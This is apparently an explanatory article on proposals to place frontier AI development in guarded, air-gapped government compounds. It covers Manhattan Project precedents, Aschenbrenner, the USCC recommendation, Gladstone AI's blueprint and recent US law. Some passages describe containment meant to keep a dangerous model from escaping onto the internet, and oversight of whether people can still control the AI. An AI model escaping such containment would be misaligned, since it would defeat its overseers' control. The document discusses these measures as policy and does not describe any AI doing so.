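# Proposals to move frontier AI development into closed government compounds

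## What would a closed government compound for AI be, and what were the closed cities?

A closed government compound for AI is a proposed guarded site where researchers would build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their time. The state would control who works there, who enters and leaves, and what communication passes in or out. Since 2023, and more often since 2024, writers and a US congressional commission have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and some of them want it to include such a compound. Their stated goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

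The original Manhattan Project was the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Much of the work was done at three remote sites. A few years later the Soviet Union put its own bomb program into closed cities, which are towns built around secret work, and the state restricts who can enter or live in them. Russia still keeps some of them closed.

### What an AI developer consists of

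A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has researchers and engineers, a large body of code, model weights, data centers and paying customers. The researchers work in ordinary offices, mostly in big cities, and spend much of their time running small experiments to test ideas for better training. The company adds the ideas that work to its code. A full training run uses that code on many thousands of specialized chips in a data center, which may be hundreds of miles from the office. Over weeks or months, the code adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

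Customers of these companies do not normally receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to a data center, where computers use copies of the weights to produce the answers.

A developer also has algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. They are in the code, but staff also remember them, and many are short enough to explain in conversation. Stolen weights give a thief one model, while a rival who learns the methods and has enough chips can use them on the next model too.

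A compound would enclose the researchers, the code, the weights of the newest models and at least the computers used for experiments. Whether it would also include the largest data centers depends on the design. Customers would remain outside, a difficulty the atomic bomb program didn't face because it sold nothing. A company that still serves the public has to keep the weights of its commercial models on machines that accept requests from the internet. It could keep only its unreleased models inside the compound, or it could stop selling access to its models.

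### Air gaps, SCIFs and clearances

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and the outside. People can still move data across it, usually by copying files to a removable device such as a USB drive and carrying the device to the other machine, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes.

A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a place the US government has approved for its most restricted classified work, much of it concerning intelligence sources and methods. The federal glossary definition, NIST's *sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF)*, covers anything from a single room to a group of buildings or an entire installation. *ICD 705*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on these facilities, allows people to store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information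 only inside an accredited one. An AI company's unpublished methods are trade secrets, so this rule would apply to them only if the government first classified the work at that level. Classified networks, kept off the public internet, link many SCIFs to one another.

A security clearance is a government decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Under compartmentalization, managers give even cleared workers only the information they need for their own tasks. The Manhattan Project pioneered or refined this practice and so set the template for the secret programs of the Cold War, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In one example from the Department of Energy's official history (2010), a military policeman told a worker at a uranium plant in Tennessee that she and her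 co-workers should flee at once if she ever noticed an unfamiliar odor, and that he could not tell her more. Many of the project's employees learned what they had been working on from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford

President Roosevelt approved the full-scale bomb program on December 28, 1942. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it through a new unit, the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, and had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The Army bought the land, set the deadlines and controlled security, but hired universities and large companies to do most of the scientific and industrial work.

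An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that a plant has to separate from the common form, and plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor. In 1942 nobody had made either material in quantity or designed a weapon that would use them.

Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, on a mesa in northern New Mexico. Early in 1942 the design research was scattered over half a dozen universities, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who headed it, concluded that only a special laboratory could coordinate it, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos*. Oppenheimer wanted the laboratory to be secret and isolated, but he wanted its scientists to exchange ideas freely. Groves agreed, although this meant suspending compartmentalization among the scientists at the project's most closely guarded site. The Army bought out a boys' boarding school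 late in 1942, the University of California contracted to provide personnel and supplies, and the first recruits arrived in March 1943.

Groves had also wanted the scientists to serve in uniform, as officers. Several of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, including Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who did not think a military environment suited research. According to the Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos*, the compromise left Oppenheimer in charge of all scientific work and the Army in charge of the post. The Army put up a barbed wire fence, posted armed guards, censored the mail and forbade scientists to travel more than 100 miles. Inside the fence, a second set of gates closed off the technical area from the rest of the town.

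Oak Ridge, in the hills west of Knoxville, Tennessee, produced enriched uranium, which has an increased share of uranium-235. The government took about 59,000 acres there in the autumn of 1942. Roughly 3,000 residents had to leave, often with only a few weeks to relocate, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge*. Three plants each used a different separation method, and in 1944 Groves decided to feed the slightly enriched output of the weaker methods into the strongest, the electromagnetic plant Y-12. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built Y-12, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation operated it. The chemical company DuPont built an experimental reactor on the same reservation. The Army planned the town for 13,000 people, but it grew to about 75,000. It was a closed city from 1942 to 1949.

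Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, produced plutonium. The original plan was to produce it at Oak Ridge as well, but that site had too little room and generating power, and an accident there could have endangered nearby Knoxville. In December 1942 an Army colonel and two DuPont engineers toured the West and chose Hanford for its isolation, its water and the electricity from two large dams. DuPont built and ran the plant for its costs plus one dollar. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works* dates the first reactor's startup to September 27, 1944, and the arrival of the first small shipment of plutonium at Los Alamos to February 2, 1945.

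### Arzamas-16 and the Soviet closed cities

The Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos was Arzamas-16. In 1946 the Soviet government set up a weapons design bureau, KB-11, in Sarov, a town east of Moscow built around an Orthodox monastery. It removed the town from all unclassified maps and gave it a series of cover names. The best known is Arzamas-16, after another town in the region. Yulii Khariton led the scientific work, and the bureau developed the first Soviet atomic bomb there in the late 1940s. As in the United States, production took place elsewhere. The plutonium came from another closed city, Chelyabinsk-40, in the Urals.

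The big difference from the American towns is how long the closure has lasted. Oak Ridge was closed for seven years, while Sarov has been closed for eighty, although it got its old name back in 1995. Soldiers patrol the fence, and Russians who live elsewhere need permission to enter, just as foreigners do. An explosion there killed five people this month, on December 3. ABC News' *Blast inside Russia's main nuclear research center kills 5, officials say* (2026) describes Sarov as a "secretive city". The closure is still official, and The Insider's *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center* (2026) calls Sarov a closed city.

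### Laboratories and production sites

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were at Oak Ridge and Hanford, production sites where a large workforce ran machinery to make nuclear material. People who invoke the project tend to picture Los Alamos, a laboratory town where the staff worked out ideas and argued about them. Many of the control panel operators at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant were young women from East Tennessee high schools, who each watched two panels without being told, or needing to know, what the dials measured.

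In AI, a research campus corresponds to Los Alamos and a data center to Oak Ridge or Hanford. Their requirements differ much as they did in 1942. For the Tennessee plants, planners looked for 150,000 kilowatts of electricity, 370,000 gallons of water a minute, firm ground and a nearby supply of labor. A data center also needs land, power and usually water for cooling, and it takes far more people to build than to run. A campus mainly needs researchers who can talk to each other. The two can be in different places and isolated to different degrees. A government could fence off a data center in the desert and leave the researchers in San Francisco, or guard the researchers more closely than the machines.

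Design and production were not completely separate during the war. Los Alamos purified plutonium and built the bombs as well as designing them, and Groves moved some of the production and assembly elsewhere only afterward. Much of the development work for the plants also took place outside the three sites. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed the machines for Y-12, and the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked out the water-cooled reactor design for Hanford. Both laboratories were on university premises in large urban areas.

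The comparison fits least well in the exchanges between laboratory and factory. Los Alamos sent out requirements and got back enriched uranium and plutonium. In July 1943, for instance, Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimated, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. That sort of exchange can run on letters, visits and occasional shipments. AI researchers, by contrast, start experiments on distant chips many times a day and read the results as they come in. If their campus and data center are in different places, they need a fast private line between them, and an air gap would have to enclose both sites and the line.

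### Five measures in one phrase

"A Manhattan Project for AI" can mean any of five things, or several at once:

1. State funding: the government pays for some or all of the work.
2. Merger into one project: the staff and computers of rival developers come under a single management.
3. Relocation: researchers move to a new place to work, and perhaps to live.
4. A guarded site: the state controls entry, exit and who may work there.
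5. An air gap: the computers have no connection to outside networks.

An argument for one of these is not necessarily an argument for the next. A government that mainly wants more computing power could pay only for data centers. One that mainly fears theft could require guards and an air gap at each company and let the companies keep competing.

The wartime program applied these measures unevenly. The federal government funded every part of it, including laboratories at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley that stayed where they were. Merger went furthest at Los Alamos, which brought scientists from universities across the country into one organization, while separate companies ran the factories under Army direction. Even some leading physicists did not relocate. Rabi consulted for Los Alamos but never moved there, and Lawrence kept working from Berkeley, with trips to Tennessee. A company can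 also set up a guarded site without relocating, by adding guards, badge readers and a SCIF to the building it already occupies.

The air gap has no direct precedent in the 1940s, because there were no computer networks to disconnect. The closest measures were censorship and travel limits, which restricted people. An air gap isolates computers but not the people who use them, so a researcher may still go home every evening knowing an algorithmic secret. Conversely, a closed city can be online. Sarov is fenced and patrolled, and it has a municipal website.

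## Who has called for one, and what exactly did each ask for?

The first writers to propose a sealed site for AI wanted to contain the AI itself. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, described a thought experiment called "the island" in the Financial Times. In it, researchers could build AI far beyond human ability only inside a highly secure, air-gapped facility. Governments would outlaw every other attempt, and developers could sell a system outside the facility only after proving it safe. Hogarth's model for running the facility was CERN, the jointly funded European physics laboratory near Geneva, rather than Los Alamos.

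A month later, in Politico, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". The US government would own air-gapped data centers with the highest security, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. Companies would have to train and test their riskiest models there and cooperate on safety research, but they would remain separate. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single, highly secure institution supported by its member states. No one else in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI.

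The American proposals since 2024 have mainly aimed to beat China or to keep Chinese spies out. Stopping spies requires a government to control the researchers as well as the computers, whereas sealing off the computers may be enough to stop an AI from escaping.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known version of the argument about spies came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Relocation is a small part of the essay. Aschenbrenner wrote that by "late 26/27/28", the earliest of which is now, a core team of a few hundred researchers "will move to a secure location" while a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built at record speed. He signs off with "See you in the desert,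 friends" but doesn't otherwise say where the location would be.

Elsewhere in the essay he says the core researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work from a SCIF and have less freedom to leave. The government would also have to protect the data centers physically. In the series' essay on security, he adds that the data centers should be fully air-gapped.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to move slowly and then suddenly, as it had with Covid-19 and the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a uranium committee that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and in 1941 the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner thought the shock that pushed the government to act on AI might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or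 the discovery that China had infiltrated the leading companies.

He did not think this had to mean literal nationalization. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, and the companies' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading developers would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Allied countries would join, as Britain did under Churchill and Roosevelt's secret wartime agreement on nuclear weapons.

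Aschenbrenner predicts that the state will step in whether or not anyone likes it. He calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive", but much of the essay argues that the state should step in. He calls the project the only sane option and says starting early would be better than starting late. He argues that private companies cannot protect their work from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also thinks commercial competition would push companies to cut corners on safety, and that only a government could stop hostile states from building their own superintelligence.

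These are arguments for government control and for much tighter security. They don't show that the researchers have to move, and the essay gives no separate reason for preferring a remote site.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took up the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its members. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report, but it can only make recommendations.

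An AGI program came first among the 32 recommendations for 2024. The exact wording is in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners asked Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be to race to AGI and acquire it, and they listed two specific actions:

- Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, so that it can sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others.
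- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest US defense priority rating, and a supplier has to fill a DX-rated order before its other orders.

The commissioners' text does not mention a site, relocation, guards, clearances, an air gap or theft. It also doesn't specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program. The money would go to multiple companies, so the proposal doesn't require even a merger. A contractor could take the funding, get priority for electrical equipment and keep working in the same offices.

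People nevertheless cite the recommendation in support of much more than it contains. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), for example, presents it as the most formal of the "growing calls for deeper government involvement in securing frontier AI research". The commissioners did want deeper government involvement, but for speed and scale rather than security.

The recommendation also defines its goal, AGI, in two different ways. It first describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought, then says such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI could meet the first standard long before the second, and Congress would have no way to tell which one it had funded.

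The report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, gives the reasoning. The commissioners argue that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and collect the economic benefits far into the century. They describe China's long history of national technology programs, beginning with Project 596, which produced its first atomic bomb in 1964. However, they find that the United States is ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and they call China's success in AI mixed. They also find that China has many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models, but their key findings do not include a Chinese race to AGI.

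Commissioner Mike Kuiken, who had worked on the recommendation with Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, later discussed its origins on ChinaTalk's podcast *The China Commission's Report*. He thought the commission had been "way ahead of the curve". The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that government action had turned out to be unnecessary because a few trillion dollars of global capitalism had done the job. That is a fair answer to a request for money and speed, but it doesn't address Aschenbrenner's worry about spies, since paying for faster computers doesn't also buy security that could stop a foreign state.

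The commission's later reports cover other technologies. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) opens its account of the 2025 report with a call for a large effort on quantum technology. That year's second recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified. When Schneider jokingly asked whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex. The 2026 report, released on November 18, has 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) gives its main concerns as AI, chips and data security, and the topics in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include "the AI tech stack", the layers of technology from chips to applications.

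### Gladstone AI's blueprint

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, supplied most of what the commission had left out. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, they spent a year studying how a government-backed project could work or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, data center executives and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a working AI data center with former special forces operators to look for weak points.

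Much of this is hard for an outsider to check. The Harrises don't name most of the people they quote, and they blacked out many passages and randomized the length of the gaps. Their claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company rests largely on the judgment of unnamed officials.

Some people inside the companies already supported a state takeover. While the Harrises were working on an earlier report, published in March 2024, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour of an AI company and asked him to recommend nationalization. The Harrises credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the subject into the mainstream. He had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him.

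The blueprint calls for new data centers on undeveloped land in thinly populated areas, "for example in Middle America". Intelligence agencies would help design them from the start, because the specialists doubted that anyone could upgrade an existing data center to the necessary standard. The computers would stay in one region, since links between distant campuses would be too easy to attack. Research, including work on algorithms, would also move to new buildings far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder. Staff would undergo strict vetting and continuous monitoring.

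The Harrises' benchmark for protecting model weights against theft is Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states and requires, among other things, a completely isolated network. The Harrises also recommend air gaps for critical components.

The blueprint would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists consulted for it, some of them inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. The plan is therefore a public-private partnership. AI companies would build the systems, mostly with private investors' money, while officials would supervise and keep close watch on security, the chain of command, and whether people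 could still control the AI. Several leaders would have to approve the most dangerous training runs, and the project would need the power to halt development.

The Harrises also want the project to run operations against rival AI projects from the first day, and its first task would be to delay China's progress toward superintelligence. They accept that this could escalate, but argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke sabotage anyway and that defenses alone would not stop it. A government could build a fenced, air-gapped compound without running such operations.

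The commission wants the United States to race, but the Harrises want it to secure its laboratories before pushing toward superintelligence. They argue that until it does, it has no lead to protect, because China can steal whatever American researchers discover. Faster progress without strong security would then help China at least as much as the United States. By their reasoning, Congress could make matters worse if it adopted only the commission's recommendation.

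They are also less definite about whether to launch a national project than the title suggests. Much of the text describes what a project would need if one went ahead. They say many of the measures would be worth taking even without one, including sharing threat intelligence with AI companies and bringing more of the supply chain into the country.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, often comes up alongside these proposals, but it is a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In the story, the closed compound is Chinese. In mid-2026, China's leaders merge the country's leading AI companies into one effort and create a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data center and secure offices and housing to which researchers will eventually move. The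 leading American developer remains a private company. After China steals model weights, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team, and officials discuss nationalization but put it off.

The zone is part of a scenario of what could happen, so it is neither a proposal nor evidence of what China is doing.

### The dispute over China's intentions

On the day the commission's 2024 report appeared, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely criticized its top recommendation for lacking evidence. Helberg had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely went through the 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race. The commission's key findings are consistent with that criticism.

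Lovely then looked at the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. To Lovely this looked like ordinary industrial policy, and the target for the industry's size was only slightly above market forecasts for China. The plan also called for AI laws and ethical norms. He also found technical mistakes in the commission's report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a model. He drew a parallel with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had dozens.

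Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to the same 2017 plan. US technology and defense circles noticed the plan at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described a contest at least as important as the space race. Transformer argues that such talk has since crowded out useful policy in both countries and damaged international cooperation.

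Lovely argued that a commission asking for something this drastic should have shown its evidence, and he was right. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and he couldn't have shown it from the 2017 plan, which is a poor guide to what officials privately wanted seven years later.

Among proponents, the Harrises point to a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced in January 2025 within days of OpenAI's Stargate data center project. They value it at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China, or half that at the exchange rate. They also cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, made certain employees hand in their passports, that local officials warned off recruiters who tried to hire its staff, and that would-be investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first. The National Interest (2025)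 made the related argument that China is now applying the lessons of the bomb program to AI while the Trump administration misreads them.

This is better evidence than the commission gave. It shows that the state values AI and guards its experts, but not that its goal is AGI. The Harrises say only that the investment "could be viewed as" a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy. They also expect the largest American cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, most of it related to AI, and nobody takes that as proof of a government program.

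Another answer is that a government with no AGI program could steal a finished system, whatever China's plans are. Both Aschenbrenner and the Harrises treat theft as the more immediate danger. If they are right, the gap in the commission's evidence matters less. But the risk of theft supports guards and isolation, which the commission did not request, rather than the race it called for.

An American project could also start the race it was meant to win. The Harrises concede that China would notice a project of this size, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort, but they argue that China is already pushing about as hard as it can. That argument also depends on the disputed evidence about Chinese intentions.

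### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Other critics object to the comparison itself, which US officials have embraced. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds some use in them. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make decisions alone that might eventually harm millions of people, so the comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Aschenbrenner makes a similar complaint about chief executives.

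Gibbons thinks the likeness between AI and nuclear weapons doesn't extend to how they cause harm. A nuclear weapon kills directly, within half an hour of launch, while a released AI model does its damage later, when people misuse it on a large scale. No government has ever released a nuclear weapon for general use. If the main danger comes from models that customers already have, moving the laboratory into a closed compound won't reduce it unless someone inside also has the power to withhold a model from release.

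An essay in Lawfare rejects the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and attributes that idea partly to the Manhattan Project framing. The essay compares AGI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. A country benefits from such a technology by using it widely, which is difficult if it is locked in a compound.

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts the analogy because it is comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he observes that people who turn to history in a crisis tend to choose episodes that ended tolerably, such as the nuclear arms race, which governments survived. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, he adds that AI developed in the private sector, out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms.

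A 2026 editorial in China's state-run Global Times, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?*, also objects that people who see AI as a nuclear weapon assume that only a monopoly can make a country safe. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, since the same assumption underlies American limits on chip sales to China, but the editorial fairly describes how Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think about superintelligence.

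Aschenbrenner notes that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, but they came later. Private nuclear power flourished after the government had built the bomb, and Boeing used what it learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He expects superintelligence to have military uses first and civilian ones later, too. He acknowledges that a project with AI companies as partners would be far more private than any earlier program for a weapon of mass destruction, since the government never lets private companies possess a finished nuclear weapon. Congress did not know about the bomb during the war, and he would not repeat that secrecy.

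The Harrises depart from the analogy in two ways. They write that a superintelligence would give its owners much more than destructive power, so they want stronger checks on those in charge. They also think the project could never be secret the way Los Alamos was, because a data center of that size uses too much energy to hide. China would know the site existed, so security would have to protect what was inside.

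A reader commenting on *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* gives the most direct defense of the Manhattan Project analogy. The reader argues that AI, unlike electricity, aerospace and the internet, has a single choke point in the weights of the best models and the secret methods that make training cheaper. Atomic weapons had a similar choke point. This is probably the main point of disagreement. If the advantage lies in a few files and in methods known to a few hundred people, it makes sense to guard them closely. A compound would protect much less if rivals can soon work out the same methods, or if most of the value comes from using AI across an economy.

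### The proposals against the five measures

The table compares the four proposals that concern the United States government. It leaves out the island and MAGIC, which were plans for international institutions, and *AI 2027*, which was not a plan. All four proposals include public money, though Hammond wanted it for safety and the others wanted it to win a race or to secure the work. Two of the four, one by a former employee of an AI company and the other by a private firm, include relocating researchers. A congressional commission, the only official body behind any of the four, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but its proposal goes no further than public money and does not call for a closed compound.

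| Proposal | State funding | Merger into one project | Relocation | Guarded site | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Yes, for government data centers | No, but compulsory cooperation on safety | Only of risky training and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Yes, trillions for chips and power | Yes, nominally voluntary | Yes, a few hundred core researchers | Yes | Yes, in the essay on security |
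| USCC, 2024 | Yes, through multiyear contracts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | In part, for security, control and oversight | One partnership, with a merger possible | Yes, to new sites far from cities | Yes | Yes, for weights and critical components |

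## What has the United States government done so far?

On June 11, 2025, two months after the Harrises published their blueprint, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced a bill that would require the government to describe a closed compound on paper. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, would direct the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states and other well-resourced groups. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified networks.

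Most of the playbook would concern the companies as they are now. The director would look for weak points at AI developers and their data centers, work out what a thief would gain most from stealing, and suggest ways to detect and stop intrusions. The director would also have to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing AI. An analysis of that involvement would include a hypothetical initiative to build such AI "in a highly secure governmental environment". At a minimum, the NSA would have to consider:

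- cybersecurity protocols
- protection of model weights
- measures against insiders, including staff vetting and decisions on security clearances
- procedures for controlling access
- counterintelligence and other measures against espionage
- plans for contingencies and emergencies
- other ways to reduce the threat of theft

This list shares much with the Harrises' blueprint and almost nothing with the commission's request for money and speed, but every item is about theft. LaHood did not ask where the site would be, what it would cost, whether researchers would live there or who could stop a dangerous experiment. The words "if any" would also let the NSA conclude that companies could reach every useful level of security on their own.

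This bill would not authorize anyone to build anything, but it would require the NSA to deliver a final report within 270 days, including a public version. Outsiders could then compare an official design with the private ones, although the NSA could keep the details in a classified annex.

### What Congress enacted

Six months later, Congress enacted a more limited measure. Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual law on military policy, requires the NSA director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the enactment to December 18, 2025 in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

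The director has to identify the weaknesses of advanced AI, determine which parts of the supply chain or development process would help an adversary who gained access to them, and set out strategies for preventing attacks and recovering from them. The clause on a hypothetical government initiative and the question leading up to it, about which levels of security would need the government's involvement, were dropped.

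The enacted text is broader than LaHood's in that it covers sabotage as well as theft, but Congress otherwise asked for less. LaHood wanted a progress report after 90 days, visits to places where companies develop AI, and interviews with experts. Section 6601 sets no deadline and adds no report to Congress, and it lets the director work with companies but doesn't require it.

Almost a year later, it is unclear whether the section 6601 guidance exists. In March 2026 the NSA published guidance on AI supply chain risks, which CADE describes in *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The subject overlaps with section 6601, but CADE doesn't connect the document with the law. The risks CADE lists also include biased data and tampering with training data, which have little to do with stealing a model. The NSA may circulate its section 6601 guidance in classified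 form, in which case the public might never see it.

The NSA office that would have written LaHood's playbook was then called the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. Its current web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, doesn't mention the playbook. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The office's new name is therefore no sign that the NSA is building AI far more capable than people. The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, but some still use the old term, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

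### The bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its next bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. None of its eleven sections on AI revives the hypothetical initiative. Two would expand the NSA's work with companies and outside researchers.

Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign attempts to steal from AI developers, spy on them or sabotage their systems. Only developers and infrastructure operators that already supply the Defense Department or an intelligence agency could take part. The NSA could consider whether a company has employees with security clearances, or is willing to get more of them cleared. The section would bar the NSA from using the program to set standards for how anyone develops AI, so the agency couldn't use it to make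 a company disconnect its network, even after warning the company that a foreign service had entered it.

Section 704 would give company and university researchers subsidized access to a secure place to study AI security. They could test commercial models there before release if the companies agreed, but the models' developers would stay where they are.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, with AI and counterintelligence among its priorities, as Vance (2026) reports in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Last year's intelligence bill became law as part of the defense act, and this year's could too. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National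 Defense Authorization Act*. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

### Guarded data centers

The executive branch has gone further than Congress on secure facilities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence agencies. It also called for new technical standards so that these centers could resist attacks by the most capable states, as RAND's Security Level 5 requires. The agencies would use the centers to run AI on secret data, not to develop frontier AI as in the proposed compounds.

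Trump repeated the request in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. He gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing power across the national security agencies. He said it should include high-security "advanced AI computing facilities" and a range for testing AI. The work depends on Congress funding it.

A less prominent passage in the memorandum comes closer to a compound. Agencies should normally adapt commercial AI, but they may develop their own if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. A high-security data center with enough chips could train a model as well as run one, so part of a compound might already exist if a later president wanted one. Trump did not order anyone to move the researchers, who would still be in San Francisco.

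Other data centers on federal land will be private projects. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and invited private developers to build them: Idaho National Laboratory; Oak Ridge; a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky; and Savannah River in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. That October the Air Force offered companies land on five of its bases. Such sites appeal to companies because they are large and often have good access to power. Leasing one doesn't require a company to have its staff vetted by the government or to disconnect its computers from the internet.

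Congress has mostly treated data centers on military bases as an energy problem. Section 1531 of the 2026 defense act requires the secretary of defense to ensure that plans for them consider energy and usage needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1534, which is more relevant to isolation, requires a task force to develop "sandboxes", isolated and controlled computing environments in which the Defense Department can experiment with, train and develop AI. Defense staff and contractors could work in them without the department taking over a company's research.

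### Commercial models on classified computers

Los Alamos already has a commercial AI model on site. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Congress expects more such arrangements, and Section 6603 of the 2026 defense act extends the intelligence agencies' rules on AI, as far as possible, to publicly available models that the agencies host in classified environments.

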